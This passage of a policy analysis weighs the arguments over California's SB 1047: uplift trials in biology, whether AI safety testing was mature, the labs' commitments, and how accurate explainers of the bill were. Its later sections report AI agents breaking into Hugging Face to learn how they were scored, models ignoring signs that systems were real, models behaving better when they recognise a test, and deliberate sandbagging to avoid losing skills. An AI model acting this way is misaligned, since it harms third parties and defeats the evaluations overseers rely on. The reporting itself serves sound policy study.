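It was wrong to call the harms in the bill "existential", because a cyberattack that causes $500 million of damage is a disaster but does not threaten humanity's survival. "Hypothetical" was more accurate, since nobody had used an AI model to cause harm on that scale.

Lofgren also cited a July 2024 report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, advised the government not to restrict open-weight models for the time being, but to monitor them for emerging risks. This advice supports her objection to limits on release, but it is a much weaker argument against requiring tests of new models, since testing is one way to notice a new risk.

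### Why small trials could not settle the question

A result that is not statistically significant can mean that a model makes no difference, or that the trial was too small to detect one. If 5 of 50 people complete a task with a search engine and 10 of 50 complete it with a model, the success rate doubles. But chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six, so researchers would not call the result significant. RAND's trial had only four teams for each combination of tools, so it could have missed quite a large effect.

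The trials also tested existing models, while SB 1047 covered only models trained with more compute than any then in public use. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4 took about a fifth of the bill's compute threshold. A null result for GPT-4 was good evidence about that model but weaker evidence about one trained with five or fifty times as much compute.

NetChoice and its co-signers ignored this in their letter asking Newsom for a veto. They wrote "These harms are theoretical" and pointed out that nobody had misused a model to cause mass casualties. But we would expect the same if the models of 2024 were too weak to help and those of 2027 were not. They also cited a study concluding that language models cannot learn new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. That finding has little bearing on misuse, because a person can do harm with the skills a model already has.

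A commenter on *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* compared this kind of reasoning to asking why, if 2025 is real, it isn't 2025 now. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because 2025 was certain to come, whereas supporters of the bill needed a reason to expect dangerous models. Their main reason was that models had improved quickly as developers used more compute, and developers were about to use much more.

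Andrew Ng's version of the charge matched the bill's text less closely. After the veto, he wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that some people were using "science fiction narratives of dangerous AI superintelligence" to pass laws like SB 1047. Most of the harms the bill listed required only a human attacker and a model capable of assisting, though some of its supporters did worry about superintelligence. The clause about models that act with little human oversight came closest to what Ng described.

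### Wiener's evidence by the same standard

Wiener told Lofgren on August 11 that the risks were "well-documented". His evidence, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, consisted of two press articles, some experts' opinions, statements by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models might pose such a threat, and a federal standards agency's advice to test for it. None of this evidence compared people using a model with people using a search engine.

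Wiener quoted an expert who had tested a model intensively and said that such tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" in a year. That compares the model with earlier models, not with a search engine. An expert's impression is also a poor guide to what a beginner could do, because an expert can recognize a good answer and discard a bad one. Wiener cited OpenAI's 2023 safety document on GPT-4 but left out the company's 2024 trial of the model, which was much more relevant.

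Wiener's best-known witness was Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Esvelt expected advanced models to be able to create new pathogens soon, and warned that "today we cannot defend against those things". That warning is about weak defenses against new diseases, and it would be serious even if models added nothing. According to Courthouse News, Esvelt thought existing models were not yet good enough to pose that level of risk, because they made errors that would mislead an attacker. He agreed with the bill's opponents on this point, though he thought models might become good enough in two to five years.

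Esvelt's own research was not conclusive either. He co-wrote the biosecurity study that Kapoor and colleagues found incomplete. In 2025 he reported a small trial in which biologists tried to predict the dangers of an unfamiliar kind of organism. Those with a language model did slightly worse than those without, though the difference was not significant. Some of the model's false statements misled its users.

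Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, were more careful about timing. They wrote of "severe risks posed by the next generation of AI". They knew the technology well, so their forecast is a reason to take the danger seriously and test for it, but it was not a measurement of uplift.

Wiener made a weaker argument in the Courthouse News article. He asked why opponents would fight a bill about a threat they believed was fictional, and answered that they knew it was real. But a company may reasonably oppose an expensive rule even if it thinks the danger is imaginary.

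Wiener was right to worry about future models, but "well-documented" was too strong. In August 2024, he could have said that existing models had shown no clear uplift, that the next ones might, and that the bill would make developers check.

### Better answers than the virologists

Models improved quickly at biology tests after the veto. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialties, according to *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), a post by METR, a research organization that tests AI models. This is evidence that models do more than repeat what a search engine finds, because the experts could search too, but it does not show that a beginner could use the answers.

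In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten participants had no technical background and worked with and without models in turn. The other 47 could program and did longer computer-based tasks, usually one each, either with models or without. Everyone could search the internet.

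Beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favor the beginners. The models alone often did better than the beginners who used them, which suggests that the beginners were not getting the most out of them. About 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

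Participants in the study knew whether they had a model, which could have affected their effort. A few found test questions published online, so the researchers stopped collecting data early for one of the tests. But these problems seem too small to explain a fourfold difference. On written biology problems, models clearly gave much more help than a search engine.

### In the laboratory

A person who can describe an experiment may still be unable to do it. Laboratory work needs steady hands and a sense of when something looks wrong, which people usually learn from practice or from a colleague. Earlier hands-on trials had ten participants at most. In one, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees were given a harmless genetic engineering task, and using a model had a slight but not significant benefit.

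Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a far larger trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either only the internet or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that represented the work of producing a virus. The researchers gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

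The study tested the opponents' claim almost exactly, since its internet group had Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent).

Because so few people succeeded, the trial could not estimate the models' effect precisely. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues therefore looked at other measures. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8 percent of the people with models succeeded against 55.3 percent without, just short of statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the tasks, a larger share of the model group got that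 far.

Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Mid-2025 models probably helped beginners a little, but an effect as large as the one on written tests is unlikely.

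The participants' opinions were consistent with this. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Participants who had models became less convinced over time that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. The models often recommended the wrong materials for the task that depended most on exact details.

The table lists these trials with those from 2024 and one that Anthropic reported in 2026 for its Claude Mythos Preview model. The comparison group in every trial could use the internet.

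| Trial | Participants | Work | Result with models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAND, 2024 | 36 people in 12 teams | Written plans | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Written answers | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students; not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 beginners | Test questions and computer-based tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |
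| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 biologists at doctoral level | Written plans | Average score of 0.64, against 0.37 without models; significant |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 people, mostly beginners | Laboratory work | 5.2 percent finished, against 6.6 percent without models; not significant |

The results conflict less than they seem to. The Zhang and Hong trials used models from about the same time, so the models were probably not the main reason their results differed. The difference more likely came from the work being tested, which fits the earlier suggestion by Kapoor and colleagues that information might not be the main obstacle.

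### Experts may gain more than beginners

*LLMs Didn't Help Novices Build Viruses*, a post about the Hong trial, argues that researchers were testing the wrong people. Experts already have laboratory skills and need less help to become dangerous, so a model would make them dangerous before it did the same for beginners. Some evidence supports this. In OpenAI's 2024 test, experts gained more accuracy than students. In Anthropic's 2026 test, biologists improved substantially, although even their best plans were not fully workable.

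Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with experts, so the Hong result is weak evidence that models are safe when trained biologists use them. But far fewer people have that training, and a group of experts could already do a good deal without a model.

Developers acted without waiting for laboratory evidence. Anthropic ran trials in which beginners planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and Zhang and colleagues report that the uplift Anthropic found contributed to its stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. They also note that earlier uplift trials were extremely small, with perhaps eight to ten participants. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a precautionary "high" rating in August 2025.

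These decisions show that two leading companies no longer thought they could rule the danger out, but not that the danger was real, because a careful company adds safeguards before it is sure. The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto drew on the companies' own reports when it described "concerning capability jumps", and the California State Senate quoted that passage in a press release for SB 53. But the Hong trial showed that a jump in a model's capabilities is not the same as uplift.

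According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools. It adds that a comparison at release is not enough for an open-weight model, because people can modify the model afterwards.

### When models broke in by themselves

The search-engine comparison assumes that a person asks for information and then acts on it. SB 1047 also covered cyberattacks that a model carried out and harm from models acting with little human oversight. The public-information exclusion would not have helped developers much in those cases, since it applied to harm from information a model gave someone.

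In early 2024, the evidence on cyberattacks also favored the opponents. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open-weight models added little to the risk from automated searches for software weaknesses, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models to find and fix the weaknesses first. They noted that this judgment assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools and the balance between attack and defense would not change dramatically.

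In 2026, several companies' models broke into real systems during tests. The largest incident was the July attack on Hugging Face, over which California later sued OpenAI. METR's separate *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

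Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by Claude models between late July and early September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. One model uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless because they had played down signs that the systems were real. Meta confirmed a similar incident to CNN in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

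None of these incidents came close to a critical harm under the enrolled version of SB 1047, since nobody has reported mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The cyberattack clause also required the target to be critical infrastructure, defined as systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health in the state. A website for sharing AI models would probably not qualify. The clause on autonomous conduct did not require a particular kind of target, and it fits the incidents better, apart from the scale of the damage. The agents acted with little supervision, and a person who knowingly did what they did could have committed a crime.

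The incidents refute Midha's claim that models are no different from databases, because models broke into another company to find out how their owner was grading them, which no database has done. The incidents do not show that ordinary users' models will attack other companies unprompted, because the testers had set these models hacking tasks.

The Hugging Face attack also comes close to the evidence Casado had asked for. He had accepted the Morris worm as proof that the internet had created a new kind of threat. The worm also spread by itself, but it followed instructions its author had written in advance, while OpenAI's agents worked out their own way in and coordinated the attack among themselves. It would be difficult to accept the worm as proof of a new kind of threat and dismiss the Hugging Face attack.

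## Was safety testing mature enough to be required by law?

SB 1047 relied on developers being able to determine, before releasing a model, whether it might help cause a catastrophe. Representative Zoe Lofgren doubted this in an August 7, 2024 letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, in which she wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". She also wrote that the bill required firms to "adhere to" voluntary guidance from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and that this guidance did not yet exist.

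Lofgren was largely right about the science, and later experience has mostly supported her. Her claim about guidance described an older version of the bill and was only partly right about NIST.

### What the bill said about guidance

The spring versions of the bill did tell developers to follow outside guidance. In its analysis of the March 20 version, the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that "covered guidance" included guidance from NIST and the planned Frontier Model Division. The California Legislature's June 5 version was demanding. It required a developer without the limited duty exemption to "implement all covered guidance" before training, and its definition of that guidance also included industry best practices. Nobody could know what that would require, since the Division did not exist and companies' practices differed. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory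 (2024), Rob Sherman of Meta complained to lawmakers that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist", which fits the June 5 wording well.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then replaced both the duty and the definition with a provision that developers "shall consider applicable guidance" from the Division, NIST and other reputable standard-setting organizations. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), a transcript of the June 18 hearing, records Wiener accepting "the removal of covered guidance".

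LegiScan lists two new versions of the bill, dated June 20 and July 3, between that hearing and Lofgren's letter. The enrolled version still says "shall consider", so she was almost certainly describing a duty that had been removed seven weeks earlier. Two days after her letter, the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) repeated her claim in nearly the same words.

The enrolled version required developers to consider NIST's guidance, not to adhere to it. A developer that read the guidance, decided that part of it did not suit its model and wrote down why would have met that duty. The guidance could still have mattered in court, because a company that ignored sensible advice would have found it harder to show reasonable care. But Lofgren overstated this when she wrote that the bill based its liability provisions on "hypothetical guidance".

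### What NIST had published

By the time Lofgren wrote, NIST had published two final documents and one important draft. The first final document, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, gave general advice for AI systems of every kind. The second, a supplement on generative AI published on July 26, 2024, listed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks to manage.

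The draft came out the same day and was closer to the bill's subject. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* advised developers to predict how people might misuse a model, measure that risk and delay its release until they had dealt with the risk. NIST took comments until September and issued a second draft in January 2025.

So some guidance existed on August 7, but the most relevant document was a draft less than two weeks old. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener pointed to the draft but conceded too much when he wrote that NIST had "not yet issued final guidance", since his own footnotes cited the final supplement. *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi's reply to House Democrats from the sponsor Encode Justice, correctly said that the bill did not make NIST's guidance a requirement. But it described the July guidance on foundation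 models as released without mentioning that it was a draft.

Lofgren made a stronger point in her next sentence, writing that no standardized evaluations existed that would let a developer confirm "with confidence" that a system could cause a critical harm. NIST's documents did not fill that gap, because NIST told developers to measure the risk of misuse without specifying a test and a passing score. Even Brookings, which was mostly critical of the bill's opponents, accepted that best practices for finding out what a model can do were still developing.

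Wiener answered that a legislature that waits for completely clear standards will never pass a law, and that referring to outside guidance would let the rules improve with the field. This is a good defense of "shall consider" but not of "implement all covered guidance", which would have bound developers to documents nobody had yet written.

### The evidence in the letter to the Speaker

Lofgren returned to the subject on August 19 in a letter with Representative Anna Eshoo to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote that AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge". They no longer said that firms had to adhere to missing guidance, and they praised NIST's risk management framework as a major milestone. They cited two papers to show that researchers disagreed about scope, taxonomies and definitions.

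In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo responded to reports of "emergent abilities", skills that small models lack and that appear suddenly in larger ones. They argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests.

A model's test score can rise sharply even when its underlying skill improves steadily. Suppose a model has to give a five-digit answer, its errors on each digit are independent, and the test gives credit only if all five digits are right. If the model gets each digit right 50 percent of the time, it gets the whole answer right 0.5^5 of the time, or about 3 percent. At 70 percent per digit it scores about 17 percent, and at 90 percent it scores about 59 percent.

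When Schaeffer's team rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic tests by the number of wrong digits, the sudden jumps became steady improvement. In a large public collection of tests, they found that more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, one of which gave credit only for an exact match. They also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

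Lofgren and Eshoo wrote in their footnote that this analysis "debunked" a report that had found emergent capabilities and "sparks of artificial general intelligence". They seem to have merged two works. A 2022 paper led by Jason Wei of Google popularized the term "emergent abilities", while the "sparks" phrase comes from a 2023 Microsoft paper about GPT-4. Schaeffer's team did not examine the Microsoft paper's experiments, and it said it was not claiming that large models cannot have emergent abilities.

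The finding also doesn't count against SB 1047. The models still improve, and smooth improvement would make it easier for a developer to predict, before training a larger model, what it could do. The harsh scoring rule is also the relevant one for many dangers, because an attacker who gets four out of five steps right may still have nothing that works.

In June 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues published a paper that would have supported the letter's argument better. They found that scores on multiple-choice tests were hard to predict from a model's scale because they depend on the probability the model assigns to each wrong answer as well as to the right one. This finding supports the view that developers could not reliably forecast test results before training.

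The other citation was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, which Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe presented at a workshop in 2020. They examined real failures of AI systems and argued that safety researchers defined the subject too narrowly, mostly studying how a system's behavior departs from its designer's intent and paying too little attention to the people and institutions around it.

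Raji and Dobbe do support the statement that the field disagreed about its scope. But they wrote before ChatGPT and did not assess tests of whether a language model can help with weapons or cyberattacks. The disagreement also mattered less for SB 1047 than the letter implied, because the bill listed the harms it covered, and a developer did not need a general theory of AI safety to test for them.

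### Can a test of the model show how safe it is?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a March 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, that whether an output is harmful usually depends on who uses it and for what, information the model does not have. Their example was phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks people into opening a malicious link. The email's text may be identical to an honest company's message, so a model that refused to write it would also refuse honest users. They considered other defenses better, such as the filters that email services run.

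If this is right, better tests will not solve the problem, because a test of the model alone leaves out most of what determines the harm. The same is true of some of the dangers SB 1047 addressed. For example, a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question about a virus, and a developer cannot learn from a test which of them will ask it.

The argument is weaker as a case against testing. A developer can measure how much information a model can provide about a dangerous procedure without knowing who will ask, and a model that can provide very little is safe in this respect whoever uses it. The enrolled version of the bill also let the testing procedure take safeguards into account "as appropriate", so a company that sold access from its own servers could count its filters and customer monitoring, though a company that published the weights could not rely on such protections.

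Narayanan and Kapoor wanted outside experts to test models, mainly to give society early warning of what attackers would soon be able to do. SB 1047 would have served that purpose only partly, because developers would have reported the results of their assessments to the Attorney General but would not have had to warn the laboratories, power companies or software makers that might have used the information.

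### What the labs had already promised

Supporters often answered doubts about testing by pointing out that the companies had already agreed to do it. Wiener told the committee in June that companies were "literally going and publicly saying that they're going to do this", according to CalMatters. In his August letter, he called such testing "the heart of SB 1047".

He was referring to two sets of voluntary commitments. Seven American companies made the first at the White House in July 2023, and others joined later. Sixteen companies from several countries made the second at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The table compares both with the main duties in the enrolled bill.

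| Duty in the enrolled version | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test for catastrophic abilities before release | Yes, inside and outside the company, including for biology and hacking | Yes, and where appropriate before and during training |
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No | Yes, but each company sets its own limit |
| Publish a safety protocol | No, only reports on what models can do | Yes, except for sensitive details |
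| Protect the weights against theft | Yes | Yes |
| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | No | No |
| Keep test records that outsiders could use to repeat the tests | No | No |
| Report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | No, only a general promise to share information | No, only a promise to "work toward" sharing information |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | No | No, but companies explain what part outsiders play, if any |
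| Have a senior officer sign a yearly statement | No | No, only internal accountability |

Wiener was right that companies had already committed to testing. In the Seoul commitments, companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their limits. A company that had signed this could hardly call the bill's ban on dangerous releases unthinkable. But the bill's requirements for a shutdown capability, audits, deadlines and signed statements were new. SB 1047 would also have let a court overrule a company's decision about which risks were too great, which the Seoul commitments left to the company.

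The promises are also weaker evidence about the state of the science than supporters suggested. They show that companies were willing to run tests, but a company can promise to test a model without knowing whether the tests will find the danger.

Later events supported Wiener's other argument, that the public should not have to rely on promises nobody can enforce. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's first safety documentation about three weeks later. That August, sixty British legislators accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, but they could not enforce them.

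### Choosing the tests before the model exists

The June 20 version required a developer to name, before training, "specific tests and test results" that would provide reasonable assurance about the finished model. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce told the June hearing that the bill still contained "impossible pre-training requirements".

Suppose a company starts training a model in January and plans to release it in October. Under the June text, it would have had to decide in January which biology tests the model would take and what results would be acceptable. By October, the model might get nearly every question right, which would show only that the tests were too easy, or researchers might have published a much better test. The company could revise its protocol and send the new version to the Frontier Model Division within ten business days, but it would still have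 had to vouch for the original tests before anyone had seen the model.

The August amendments split this duty in two. Under the enrolled version, a company needed only a testing procedure before it began training. The procedure could describe how the company would choose its tests and account for later modifications. The company had until release to record the specific tests and results.

This answered much of the practical objection, and Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged that the amendments had added "flexibility and clarity". The drawback was that, under the final text, a company could have chosen its tests after seeing what the model could do, though a court might have held that against it. A company that names its passing score in advance cannot easily lower it when an expensive model fails.

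The amendments also shifted the disadvantage of weak tests from developers to the state. In the spring version, a developer that could not rule out a dangerous ability could not claim the exemption. Under the enrolled version, the Attorney General would have had to prove in court that a risk was unreasonable or that the developer had been careless, which would have been difficult without good tests. By late August, immature testing was more likely to make SB 1047 ineffective than impossible to obey.

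### What tests can establish now

Evaluators are best at showing that a model is too weak to be dangerous. If a model fails basic questions about laboratory work even after experts have fine-tuned it to perform as well as possible, it is unlikely to guide a beginner through making a virus. By 2025 the leading models no longer failed such questions, so evaluators could no longer rule out danger this way. But a high score does not establish that a person could use the answers, as the weaker results of the laboratory trials suggest.

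A test result also shows only the minimum a model can do. Someone may later find a better way to prompt it or connect it to better tools, and then it can do more than the evaluators saw.

A newer problem is that models can often tell when someone is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which ones came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, not far below the human score of 0.92.

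A model's ability to recognize tests matters most when the tests measure how it tends to behave. In September 2025, OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research reported that special training had cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent of test cases to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also recognized tests more often, and recognizing them made it behave better, so some of the improvement may disappear in ordinary use.

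Models can also deliberately underperform on tests of ability, which SB 1047 relied on more. In experiments that Apollo published in December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately gave wrong answers to arithmetic questions after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its skills. Evaluators can look for this by fine-tuning a model to do its best, but they then have to show that the fine-tuning worked.

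The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because more models could distinguish tests from real use. Its conclusion matches Lofgren's view of the state of the science, although its chair, Yoshua Bengio, was one of the best-known supporters of SB 1047. Testing also became a source of danger in 2026, when models broke out of badly isolated tests and into real companies' systems.

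Experience supports Wiener's view that a law could require testing despite the tests' flaws. The European Union has required developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them since August 2025, and the large companies have kept releasing models. The tests have also been useful, because poor or worrying results led companies to add protections. Lofgren, welcoming the veto, said that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data" (House Science Committee Democrats (2024)). Much of the data now available comes from the kind of tests the bill would have required.

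### Auditors and the missing standards

SB 53 left open which tests are good enough. It requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put it in September 2025. The largest developers must also describe their approach to incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices, according to the California Legislature's digest of the law. This is close to SB 1047's duty to consider guidance, except that the public can read what developers write. The approach suits an immature science, but it lets a company choose weak tests.

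Of SB 1047's requirements, independent auditing went furthest beyond existing practice. Under the June text, developers would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model, starting in 2028. The enrolled version moved the start of audits to 2026 and required them to follow "best practices for auditors", although hardly anyone had audited a developer of the models the bill covered. It also made the requirement lighter, since the auditor would write a yearly report and could not delay a release.

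Such an audit was still feasible because it examined the developer's compliance with the law. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests in its protocol, kept the records and gave the responsible staff real authority, even if nobody knows how well those tests predict a catastrophe. Judging whether the tests were good enough is harder and requires a standard.

A later California bill would have a state agency designate "independent verification organizations", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. These would be auditors with proven expertise in judging whether AI systems go substantially beyond the minimum legal requirements. The agency or the legislature would set those minimum standards. A new commission on AI standards and safety would have to be set up by July 1, 2027, almost three years after Lofgren complained that the standards did not exist.

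## Who explained the bill, and how reliable were the explanations?

In June 2024 Midha advised founders and engineers to read SB 1047 themselves, adding that most people had not yet had the chance. Anyone who didn't read it had to rely on other people's explanations. Many were available by then, but most came from people who had taken a side, and Wiener kept amending the bill after they were published.

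Two people followed the bill from start to finish. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed it, read the first text and then published *California's Effort to Strangle AI* (2024). Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported it, replied on February 14 with *On the Proposed California SB 1047*. In the spring he wrote a much longer question-and-answer post, which he condensed for the magazine Asterisk, and in August he wrote a guide to the amended text.

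Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, brought Mowshowitz's work to a wider audience in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* (2024). Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, posted his interpretation of the bill on the forum LessWrong. The bill's sponsors, legislative staff, investors and think tanks also published accounts.

| Explainer | Date and version read | Clauses quoted? | Stance and interests | Main errors | Corrections |
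| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball, *California's Effort to Strangle AI* | February; introduced text | Yes, at length | Opponent; favors open models | An honest mistake would be a felony | Narrowed one claim within days; later warned that details were out of date |
| Mowshowitz, *On the Proposed California SB 1047* | February; introduced text | Yes | Supporter; worried about human extinction | Missed a limit on starting training | Reread the bill for later posts |
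| Senate Judiciary Committee | April 2 hearing; March 20 text | Mostly paraphrase | Legislative staff | Called the shutdown duty a "kill switch" | Reported leftover wording in the bill |
| Mowshowitz, in Asterisk | May; version not stated, matches April 16 | One | Supporter | Wrong standard for the exemption | None on the page |
| Alexander, *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* | Spring; version not stated | Several | Supporter; personal link to the bill's origin | Repeated the wrong standard | A footnote qualifies the main text |
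| Greenblatt, on LessWrong | Spring; version not stated | A few phrases | Supporter; works in AI safety | Missed the same limit on training | Added a note when the exemption went |
| Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection | June 18; June 5 text with proposed changes | Yes, prints most of the text | Legislative staff, favorable | Accepted a false "catch-22" | Rewrote unclear clauses |
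| Midha, Andreessen Horowitz | June 19; June 5 text | No | Opponent; invests in AI start-ups | Developers must prove misuse impossible | None on the page |
| *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* | August; amended text | No | The bill's sponsors | Dropped parts of the definition of critical harm | None on the page |
| Mowshowitz, August guide | August; amended text | Yes, at length | Supporter | Short summary too broad on critical harm | Asked readers to report copying errors |
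| Brookings | After the August amendments | Yes | Mostly critical of opponents | Overstated the new limits on lawsuits | None known |

### Explaining the limited duty exemption

The limited duty exemption is a good test of how reliable an explanation was. It would have freed a developer from most of the bill's duties, but the Assembly committee removed it in June. Many critics described it as something every developer had to obtain. Ball (2024), in *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, said the bill's "basic mechanism" was to make developers "guarantee" that their models had no hazardous capability. Andreessen Horowitz, introducing the Midha interview, said developers would have to certify this before training. The California Chamber of Commerce went furthest, writing that the rule "illogically prevents them from training frontier models altogether".

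Mowshowitz's long spring post corrected this by setting out the steps in order. The first company to plan a covered model has no comparable model to point to, so it can't claim the exemption in advance. It has to meet the bill's other requirements before it can train. If it then finds no hazardous capability in testing, it can claim the exemption. If it does find one, it can still release the model with safeguards, as long as no unreasonable risk remains. A second company that plans a weaker model a year later can claim the exemption before training by comparing its model with the first.

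Greenblatt drew much the same chart. He also predicted that the first models above 10^26 operations would probably not be hazardous, so exemptions would be common. He thought perhaps three companies would have to justify an exemption from scratch, while the rest could argue by comparison with other models.

Mowshowitz wrote in *On the Proposed California SB 1047* that no one was saying a company could not train, "unless I am missing something". He had missed a clause that required a developer without the exemption to "refrain from initiating training" if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Ball had quoted this clause in February, but he left it out of his reply, *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* (2024). There he listed the duties that applied before training and showed that they were substantial, but ended the quotation before the clause that was his best evidence.

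Alexander noticed the clause and wanted it clarified. He thought it made less sense than the other rules because it seemed to require a company to know something about a model that did not exist yet. The committee deleted it in June. Until then, the clause supported a milder complaint than the Chamber's, which was that a company had to judge the risk of a future model. The company did not have to be certain or have a certificate to begin.

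Mowshowitz also worried, as few opponents did, that the exemption might be too easy to get. A developer could qualify by expecting its model to score lower on benchmarks than an exempt model. If the exempt model's developer had inflated its scores by training for the tests, another developer could build a more capable model that scored lower and still qualified. By June 5 the bill also required the new model to have no greater general capability, which solved part of the problem, but there was no agreed way to measure general capability.

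These explanations went out of date when the committee abolished the exemption. Greenblatt added a note to his post saying that the change made the bill more costly without improving safety, and wrote in a comment that he was now less sure the bill was good. The Asterisk article has no such note, although two of Mowshowitz's claims in it stopped being true on June 20: that developers would increasingly get exemptions "that make the requirements trivial", and that a company behind the state of the art would have little to do.

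### The committees as correctors

Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee, the first committee to analyze the bill, explained the exemption correctly for the April 2 hearing: a developer who could not make the safety determination could still train the model. They also found the words "in 2024" in the definition of a covered model, left over from an earlier draft, and reported that Wiener had agreed to remove them. But they described the shutdown duty as "a full shutdown or a 'kill switch'", so an official document already contained the opponents' favorite term for it.

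Eleven weeks later, the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out "to set the record straight", but they gave a misleading account of the exemption. They quoted the Chamber's catch-22 to explain why developers were in "an impossible position", although the clauses they reprinted with deletions at the back of the same document showed how developers could avoid it. The catch-22 was not a reasonable ground for removing the exemption, though there were others that were.

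Most of the staff's other corrections were sound, such as the statement that the bill did not ban models above a certain size. But the staff were describing the bill as they proposed to amend it, and their reassurance to open-source developers about shutdown relied on a definition they had just written. A critic who had read the June 5 text could have wrongly concluded that he had misread it.

They also wrote that the bill created no "state-sponsored licensing regime". That was literally true, but their own amendments required audit certificates before release, and these were closer to a license than anything in the earlier text.

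One of their better drafting points was that the old definition of a developer excluded "a computing cluster", and they asked whether OpenAI could escape the bill by buying one. Their argument about the word "refrain" was less convincing. They cited a dictionary to argue that a duty to refrain from releasing a dangerous model might only require a developer to try its best not to. A statute that says a company "shall" refrain from something would normally be read as a ban, though replacing the word did no harm.

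Their summary also contains a mistake. As laid out, it assigns levying fees, drafting jury instructions and updating the compute thresholds to an advisory committee on open-source AI, but the bill text further down gives all of these jobs to the Frontier Model Division. Someone who read only the summary would have thought that a panel of open-source advisers could decide which models the law covered.

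### A fault that came out in argument

Critics and explainers sometimes found real defects by arguing with each other. The best known is the retraining flaw, which made a model's original developer responsible for any amount of later training by others. Another was in the bill's test for whether a model had made a catastrophe easier.

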